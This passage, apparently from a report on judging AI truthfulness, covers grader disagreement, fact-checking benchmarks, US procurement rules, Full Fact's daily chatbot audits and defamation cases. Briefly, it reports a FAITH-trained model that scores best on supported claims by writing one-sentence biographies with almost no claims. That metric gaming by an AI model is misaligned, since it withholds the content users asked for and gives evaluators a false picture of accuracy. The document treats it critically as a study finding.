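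Claims about feelings and causes are hard for a different reason, which is that a conversation can support more than one reading. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, a customer says she is concerned because her insurance card hasn't arrived, and the summary calls her frustrated. Annotators disagreed about whether concern implied frustration. In another, the summary says that a customer chose a plan for its comprehensive coverage. He had said he was happy with the coverage, but he was also moving house, which may have been the real reason. The annotators could not agree on 31 claims about feelings and 53 about how things were related. The researchers left these out of their final set of 410, so the kappa of 0.82 describes only the claims that people can agree on.

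Agreement also varies by subject. Abu Ahmad and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.57 on whether claims in the life sciences were factual, but only 0.06 in the arts and humanities. The arts and humanities annotators gave the same verdict 73% of the time, but the kappa implies that random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about 71% of the time. With only two annotators in each field, some of the difference between fields may be due to the individuals.

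The same annotators first had to decide whether each claim was a scientific claim worth checking, and their kappa on that question was 0.29. Uscinski and Butler's complaint about uncheckable facts therefore applies to AI systems too, but people don't agree on which claims it applies to. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators both judged that 24 of their 300 supposed claims weren't claims. Some of the items their software had extracted from answers were just song titles.

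Niwa and colleagues have a label for claims that nobody could check even in principle, "Unevaluable", which covers 175 of their claims, or 9.1%. They describe four kinds:

- **Relative terms without a standard**, such as the claim that the Japanese government gives a "large" budget to scholarships for foreign students. If the claim includes the amount, it becomes checkable.
- **Hypothetical statements**, such as "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light."
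- **Statements about the speaker**, such as a chatbot's remark that it can't give details about individuals.
- **Value judgments**, such as the claim that the government should be more transparent.

Statements of the third kind may be checkable after all, by somebody who can look inside the system.

### Experts who missed planted errors

To measure checkers' accuracy, and not just their agreement, researchers need claims whose answers they already know. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check long research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed the research questions, in a field where they had published, and checked the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers had made most of these by adding an error to a real sentence, for example by dropping a qualification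 or reversing cause and effect.

The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they knew their full payment depended on passing hidden tests. In the main test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 84%. The experts' low score therefore shows mainly that they accepted false statements that looked plausible. It does not estimate how often experts misjudge ordinary claims, most of which are true.

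Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims. Where it disagreed with the current label, the experts compared its evidence with the existing reasons and decided which was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, 90.9% of the labels on the hidden claims were correct.

The experts changed their minds more often when the agent was right than when it was wrong. They accepted about four in five correct challenges to their mistakes, and were misled about one time in six when they had been right and the agent was wrong. When both had made the same mistake, the expert never corrected it. This kind of auditing depends on noticing disagreements, so it can't remove errors that people and machines share.

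### When machines disagree with themselves

An automated grader may give a different verdict when asked the same question again. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues took more than 700 hypotheses from published business research and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025; newer models have since replaced both. The answers to identical prompts were consistent only about 73% of the time. The task was harder than ordinary fact-checking because the model had to judge whether a study had supported its hypothesis without seeing the study.

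A grader can deal with this kind of inconsistency by asking the model several times and recording how the verdicts split. But repetition won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, or show how much the result depends on the set-up.

The text surrounding a claim can strongly affect an automated checker's verdict. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim and the passage that settled it, first without and then with the chatbot's full answer. The instructions told the models to judge only the claim. LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, called 54% of the claims supported without the full answer and 93% with it, apparently because it treated the answer as evidence for the claim. The other three small models also did much worse with the full answer, while the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed comparatively little.

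The choice of evidence can matter just as much. Amatya and colleagues studied VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from an answer and checks each against web search results. For biographies by an ordinary Llama model, it found support for 35% of the claims on average. When the researchers had it check the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead, the figure fell to 14%. Most of the claims that lost support were presumably facts that Wikipedia leaves out. VeriScore also varied in which claims it extracted, producing identical lists less than half the time when run twice on the same answers.

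The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of claims. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The higher figure doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than the annotators, because the claims they agreed on are probably the easier ones. On those same claims, the annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

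The automated judge in Wilde and colleagues' study also rejected too many claims. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was either right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Many of the judge's apparent errors were therefore defensible strict readings.

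Such differences can greatly affect a model's published score. Wilde and colleagues failed any answer that contained a false claim. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 contained 17 claims on average, and 41.1% of the answers failed even though the judge called only 4.3% of the claims false. A judge that wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred will fail about 16% of error-free answers with 17 claims. GPT-5.5 did best, with 91.1% of its answers passing, but the judge ran partly on GPT-5.5. The judge could search the web, which should have helped, but it may still have shared some of GPT-5.5's mistakes.

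### Tests with only one right answer

Test designers can avoid most of these disagreements by choosing questions with a single indisputable answer, as OpenAI tried to do for SimpleQA. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were still faulty. In 2025 Google researchers released *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions from which they had tried to remove wrong labels and near-duplicates.

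These precautions make a wrong answer much easier to interpret, but a high score is still weak evidence of how a model handles claims that people disagree about.

Training for such tests can make a model worse at other tasks. FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, trains a model on short questions with known answers. When asked for a biography, the trained model wrote a single sentence with fewer than one checkable claim on average. It had the highest share of supported claims of any model in the comparison because it made so few claims.

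TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "seven years' bad luck" is false. "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans had an outside participant answer 250 of the questions and marked 6% of the answers false. In each of those cases, either the participant was mistaken or the reference answer was open to dispute.

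Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that, using a few simple rules, it was possible to pick the right option in the multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. Evans and colleagues released a revised version that year.

Two AI judges can report similar overall accuracy for a set of free-form answers while disagreeing about many of the individual answers. Amatya and colleagues had GPT-4o grade several models' answers to TruthfulQA, then had gpt-oss-120b regrade them. For some models, the second judge changed up to a third of the verdicts. The untrained Llama model's overall accuracy moved only from 41.6% to 46.6%, because many of the changes cancelled out.

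### One label or all of them

Researchers usually combine several people's verdicts into one label. The rule they use can determine what happens to a disputed claim, such as the claim that the Japanese government gives a "large" budget to scholarships.

- Under a simple majority rule, it gets whichever verdict two of three graders choose.
- Niwa and colleagues keep "Unevaluable" only if all three annotators choose it. If two choose it and the third finds a passage that seems to support the claim, the label is "Supported".
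- Wilde and colleagues tell graders to reserve "false" for claims that the evidence clearly contradicts, and to mark ambiguous ones "true".
- Shin and colleagues would drop the claim if their annotators could not agree on it.

Each rule can make sense for its purpose, but a reader who sees only the final label can't tell a true claim from an ambiguous one.

For *AmbiFC* (2024), Max Glockner and colleagues collected 10,000 claims and passages of evidence from Wikipedia, and kept every verdict from the people who compared them, even when those people disagreed. Disagreement was more common when a claim left out a detail or when the evidence made the claim only probable. Models predicted the verdicts best when they were trained on the full distribution of verdicts.

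Estimating how opinion on a claim is distributed takes more than a few graders. Suppose that 60% of all qualified people would call a claim true. About 28% of three-person panels would then be unanimous (0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28), including about 6% that would agree the claim is false. Large panels are expensive, since Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for only three annotators. Evaluators could save money by starting with three people and adding more only for a sample of claims and for those on which the three disagree.

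The share of graders who call a claim true is neither the probability that it is true nor the degree to which it is true, as with the students who judged whether a man was tall. For claims with a definite answer, such as the date of a treaty, the distribution of verdicts mostly measures the graders' mistakes, and the grader should replace it with the right answer once somebody finds it.

### Error or indeterminacy

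A split of two to one looks the same whether one grader was careless or the claim has no settled truth value. Several checks can help to separate the two:

1. **Include claims with known answers.** If a grader often gets these wrong, her other disagreements are probably errors too. The test claims need a realistic mix of true and false, or they will reward people who reject everything.
2. **Ask the same grader again later.** A grader who contradicts herself may have been careless or may have found the case borderline. If two graders each stick to opposite verdicts, they are more likely to be using different standards or evidence.
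3. **Exchange the evidence.** If one grader changes her mind on seeing a document the other had found, the claim had an answer and she had missed it.
4. **Make the wording exact.** If graders agree once a number replaces "large" or "most", the vague word caused the dispute.
5. **Add graders and context.** Occasional mistakes matter less as the panel grows, whereas a real division remains.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski asked people how likely one sentence was to be true given another, and collected about 50 judgments for each pair. Many disagreements persisted with more people and more context, so carelessness was not a good explanation.

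None of these checks is conclusive. Graders who discuss a claim may agree because one of them is more persuasive, and a whole panel can share a misconception. Researchers can also mislead themselves by rechecking only the cases where a machine disagrees with the labels. Huang and colleagues did this for SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and raised their checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of the original labels may have been faulty, but this kind of review can only raise the score, because nobody rechecks the cases where the checker and the label agree on a wrong answer.

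For the claim about the Security Council, the third and fourth checks would probably be enough. Suppose the experts pool their sources and agree that 100 of the UN's 193 member states have openly said the Council's structure lacks legitimacy. If both now accept that "most" is true, they had disagreed only because one of them had missed some speeches. If one still says that 52% is too few to count as "most", they disagree about what the word means. The grader can then mark "100 of 193 states" true and record that the verdict on "most states" depends on the threshold.

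## What rules and audits can require of AI systems

Since December 2025, the United States government has had a truthfulness rule for the language models it buys. An official who has to decide whether a company broke such a rule can't just record a disagreement, as two experts could if they differed on whether 100 of 193 states are "most states".

### Buying a truthful model

The rule comes from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies' spending. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), directs agencies to write two principles into their contracts. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge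 uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can easily see them.

The rule's wording on uncertainty fits the minimum wage well. Studies conflict on whether minimum wage laws destroy jobs, so a model that flatly states that they do would break the rule. The wording also fits a bill that comes to a vote next year. It fits Aristotle and the man with thinning hair badly, because a grader can have complete and consistent information about both men and still not know whether to call Aristotle a scientist or the other man bald.

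Every vendor has to supply at least:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if it thinks the use requires it, such as for a public chatbot. It can request the model's standing instructions for handling cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". The last of these comes closest to covering questions with no single correct answer. The agency can also ask how the model's accuracy or honesty on ambiguous questions compares with its scores on straightforward ones. Where practicable, it should not demand secrets such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

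OMB applied the rule to new purchases immediately and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, including a procedure for staff to report bad answers. Under the memorandum, agencies should make the terms a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

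The requirement provides no way to determine whether an answer is accurate. It includes no test questions, pass mark or panel to settle disputes. A vendor could submit an excellent score on SimpleQA, but that test leaves out nearly every kind of disputed claim, so an official would still have to decide whether the model's answer about the minimum wage was truthful. An official who dislikes an answer could call it untruthful, and a vendor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to give in. Evans and colleagues worried about this kind of political capture.

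One advantage of a disclosure rule is that anyone with access to the file can check whether a vendor supplied its test scores, even if they disagree about every question in the test. The rule also allows for agencies needing different things from a model. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality. And people would be far more tempted to gain control of a central list of correct answers than a list of documents. The case for disclosure would be stronger if agencies had to publish what they receive, but OMB doesn't require that, so usually only the agency can judge whether the disclosures are any good.

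### The Department of Energy's contract clause

The Department of Energy changed the definition of truth-seeking when it turned the principles into a contract clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to contracting officers, dated 8 May, about two months after OMB's deadline. The letter repeats OMB's definition, including the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but the attached clause, which contractors sign, defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

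The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, such as curated data and suitable tests. It can keep that promise even if many of the answers are wrong. This duty of care is easier to enforce than a duty to be right, and fairer to a vendor whose model repeats an error that everybody else believed. The duty to admit uncertainty has mostly moved from the answers to the documentation, where the contractor has to list the subjects on which the system is less reliable and warn users about them. Someone who asks about the minimum wage could therefore get an answer with no caveats, even though the manual contains a warning about economics.

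The Department of Energy's clause is more specific about remedies. If the government reports "repeated or systemic" inaccurate answers, the contractor must take reasonable steps to fix them at its own expense. The contractor must also check every year that the system still complies. If it does not fix a material violation by the deadline, the government can withhold payment, switch off particular functions or terminate the contract. The clause does not cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

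The letter also tells officials to set "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" when they invite bids, but suggests no figure. A single figure for every tool would make little sense, but a requirement of 95% accuracy means very little until somebody specifies the questions, the evidence and the judge. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence alone can greatly change a score.

### Asking the same questions every day

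In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact released *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a test that compares chatbots' answers with written benchmark answers. The appendix includes the questions and benchmark answers, which OMB did not provide, so a company that thinks an answer was marked unfairly can point to the sentence it disputes.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, lists the five models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. From mid-July, Full Fact asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. That would come to about 7,700 answers if no day was missed. Staff marked answers by hand on five criteria:

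- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, names good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
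- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

Factuality and timeliness are easy to check against a benchmark answer, and checking consistency doesn't require one. Balance is much harder to check because the marker has to decide which views the answer should include.

Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports a worse result from a trial earlier in the year, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The two tests are hardly comparable, though, because in the earlier one Full Fact had collected mistakes about material such as misleading videos. In one case, Grok said that a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv.

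The mistakes in the daily test were smaller and harder to notice. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the answer includes people who arrived on 1 August. A reader shown the working might have spotted this, but the figure alone looks like an official statistic.

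Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The question is ambiguous because the men's team last won in 1966 and the women's team in 2025. But 2022 is wrong for either team, so a grader can mark it false without deciding which team the user meant.

This variation makes daily testing important. Suppose a model gives an outdated answer one day in five, at random. It will pass a single test 80% of the time, but ten daily tests in a row only about 11% of the time. Twenty-two questions are still very few, and the results are weak evidence of how a model handles other subjects.

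### One answer for four nations

Full Fact also found that when rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it.

Voter ID, one of the subjects in the test, shows how much a correct answer has to include. A voter in Scotland needs photo ID to vote in person in a general election, but not in an election to the Scottish Parliament. So even "In Scotland, you need photo ID to vote" leaves out the kind of election. A grader should treat "You need photo ID to vote" as incomplete if the user didn't mention a place or an election. "You need photo ID to vote anywhere in the UK" is false for some elections. Full Fact's complaint is mostly about answers that lead users to believe they need ID everywhere in the UK without quite saying so.

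A chatbot could easily ask where the user lives or give each nation's rule in one line. If it does neither, someone may turn up without the ID she needs, or stay at home because she wrongly thinks she needs it.

Checking an official source does not guarantee a correct answer, because the source may be out of date. Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute (ODI), which built a separate test of questions about British public services, wants models to stick closely to authoritative sources such as gov.uk, which is good advice in general. But when Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website gave the same £8.86 for people in catered accommodation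 until the council corrected it in September 2026. A chatbot that cited the council in August would have relied on an official source and still given a figure that was more than a year out of date. A grader might excuse the first such answer, but a system that can search the web could also have found the current rate.

### Why audits report such different error rates

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an American audit of seven chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections, conducted in October for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of all the answers, 5.1% contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter.

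In May, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

A reporter could cite one audit to say that chatbots get elections wrong 5% of the time and another to say 90%. The two audits tested different chatbots with different questions, several months apart. The 90% figure also combines three kinds of failure, so it presumably includes answers that were entirely true but relied on a state-owned news outlet. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade answers, with input from experts, and AI graders can interpret claims much more strictly than people do. A rule that sets a maximum error rate would need to specify which kinds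 of failure count as errors.

A rule requiring audits would also need to specify which version of the product to test. In the October audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, the worst rate NPR reports. Its developer, Anthropic, objected that the researchers had run some of the tests through a programming interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. An audit meant to protect voters should test the version voters use, and publishing the comparison would settle the objection more convincingly than describing it.

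### Careless speech

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that the main problem is tone. A chatbot sounds equally confident whether its answer is correct, outdated or about something that hasn't happened yet. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had already called such answers "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They use the term for plausible, helpful-sounding and confident answers that contain factual mistakes, misleading references or biased information.

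A person given one wrong benefit rate loses a little money or time. Wachter and colleagues worry that millions of small, unnoticed mistakes could gradually degrade science, education and the shared facts that a democracy relies on. They also expect knowledge to become more uniform as many people receive the same answers, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do.

They looked for an existing duty to tell the truth in European human rights law and in the EU's rules on AI, online platforms and product liability, but found only limited duties in particular sectors. They therefore propose a new duty for language model providers to reduce careless speech. It would apply to the provider's overall conduct, whereas Evans and colleagues' negligence standard applies to each statement. A provider could comply even if its model still made some mistakes, as under the Department of Energy's clause.

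A provider couldn't comply just by choosing one answer to a question that has no agreed answer. Wachter and colleagues count biased information as careless speech, along with false information, so presenting one side's view of the minimum wage as neutral would be a problem even if nobody could prove that view wrong. They also want open, democratic processes to help align models with truth, so that companies don't decide alone what is true.

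I expect a vote could more easily settle how a chatbot should present the minimum wage than what effects the minimum wage has. A democratic process can reasonably require models to mention both sides, but it is not an especially reliable way to find out which side is right. For example, voters in the sixteenth century might well have endorsed leeches as a medical treatment.

A duty to be truthful would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to show that a provider's small errors had damaged public knowledge when newspapers, politicians and other chatbots make errors too. A general duty would face difficulties in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. The duty seems most workable for published official facts that change, the area where Full Fact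 has been testing.

### What a court can call false

Defamation law has long had to separate claims that a court can judge from claims that it can't. The main US case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. A newspaper columnist had written that Michael Milkovich, a school wrestling coach, lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that this was opinion and so could not be defamatory.

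The Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinion, noting that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". Liability depends on whether the statement implies something that evidence could prove false. On a matter of public concern, at least in a case against the media, the plaintiff has to prove falsity, which is impossible if the statement has no factual content to test. The law also protects statements that no reasonable listener would take as fact, such as obvious exaggeration.

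The accusation against Milkovich passed the test because a court could compare his statements to the athletic association with his later testimony. By contrast, the Court gave as an example of a protected remark the statement that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

A court would probably treat a chatbot's claim that a living biologist "isn't a real scientist" as opinion if the claim means only that her work falls short of some ideal. But if the context implies that she has no degree and made up her results, a court can check both. Adding "in my view" would not change this. The test resembles the method for disputed definitions, in which a grader removes the word "scientist" and checks whether a factual disagreement remains.

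A defamation case requires more than a provably false statement, as *Walters v. OpenAI* shows. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a web link. ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the summary was false and never published it.

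In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. He had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he had information that contradicted it.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and as a public figure he would also have had to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk.
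- He had suffered no damages that he could recover.

Some of this reasoning would be worrying if other courts extended it. Nearly every chatbot carries a general warning that it can make mistakes, so if that were enough, hardly any output would count as a statement of fact. But Riehl had more than a general warning, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A plaintiff with evidence of lost business might also do better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, claiming that Google had shown customers an AI-written search summary with the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

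Defamation law offers little help with most of the claims that graders find hard to judge. It protects the reputations of identifiable people and businesses, so nobody can use it to sue over a chatbot's errors about Aristotle or the minimum wage.

### Six requirements and four claims

A regulator or auditor could choose from at least six requirements. The table shows what each would mean for four of the troublesome claims.

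| Requirement | "Aristotle was a scientist." | "He is tall", of a man of 180 cm | "The bill will pass next year." | "Minimum wage laws do not reduce employment." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no claim that is false on every reasonable reading | Allowed | Allowed | No verdict until the year ends or the bill passes | Allowed |
| State the definition or parameter used | Add "in the sense of a systematic student of nature" | Give his height | Say what counts as passing | Name the country and the size of the increase |
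| Give a probability and criteria for forecasts | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | "70% likely to become law by 31 December" | Doesn't apply |
| Match confidence to the evidence | Little effect | Little effect | Less certain wording | "Do not seem to substantially reduce" |
| Report the range of expert views | Mention the historians' definitions | No experts to ask | Report several forecasts | Report surveys of economists |
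| Correct errors | Nothing to correct | Nothing to correct | Stop repeating the forecast if the bill fails | Correct any overstatement of the evidence |

The easiest rule to defend is a ban on claims that are false on every reasonable reading. An outside checker needs only the answer, a list of readings and the facts, and users lose only false claims. The ban would have covered the football answer of 2022. But it sets a very low standard. "Minimum wage laws destroy jobs" and its opposite both pass, because nobody can show that either is false. "The sale ends on 4/5" passes if the sale ends on April 5, even though British customers would read the date as 4 May. The rule would also need an exception for forecasts, or it would penalize every sensible prediction that turned out wrong.

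Requiring AI systems to state the definition or parameter they use would resolve the Aristotle case and most of the four-nations problem. A checker can see whether an answer names the country, and can look for a change of definition between paragraphs. Deciding which words need a definition is harder, but it would be sensible to require one only where a different reasonable choice would reverse the answer. Defining "tall" adds little in the case of the tall man, because any exact minimum height would be arbitrary. Giving his height in centimetres adds only three words and tells the user more.

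A forecast needs both a probability and criteria for deciding whether it came true. "There is a 70% chance the bill will pass" is hard to score if people later disagree about whether passing one chamber counts, while criteria without a probability make a prediction more exact but don't show how likely it is. A checker can confirm at once that both are present, but needs many resolved forecasts to test whether the probabilities are accurate. Users may dislike narrow criteria that don't match what they wanted to know. Requiring both doesn't help with claims about how the minimum wage affects employment, even when the claim is about a future increase, because next year's employment figures won't show what would have happened without the increase.

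For questions about the minimum wage, the most important requirement is that an AI system match its confidence to the evidence. OMB's language on uncertainty comes close to requiring this. It is also among the hardest requirements for outsiders to verify. Repeated questioning can show whether a model's wording fits its own confidence, but not whether that confidence fits the evidence. Checking that requires graders to judge the evidence, and they agree much less on such judgments than on dates or official figures. The requirement also makes answers longer and less decisive, and too much caution about a settled question can mislead users.

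The range of expert views is easier to check, because a grader can compare the answer with published surveys. When the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked economists in 2013 whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, about a third agreed and about a third disagreed. A chatbot that said economists agree would be wrong, whatever the policy's actual effect on jobs. Choosing which experts to include is difficult. A range that included everyone with an opinion on the shape of the Earth would mislead users, and on many questions nobody has conducted a survey. A user who wants a straight answer also has to read a list of opinions she may not be able to weigh.

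Auditors can check compliance with a duty to correct errors by reporting a mistake and asking the question again. Repeating the question daily would show whether the correction lasts. The duty applies only once somebody has established an error, so it can cover the asylum rate but not the tall man. Wachter and colleagues discuss a German precedent from 2013, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions linking a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud", but only once it had been told about them. Later users get the corrected answer without having to do anything. Someone who already read the wrong answer won't hear about the correction unless the company records who asked what and contacts her, which many users would reasonably refuse.
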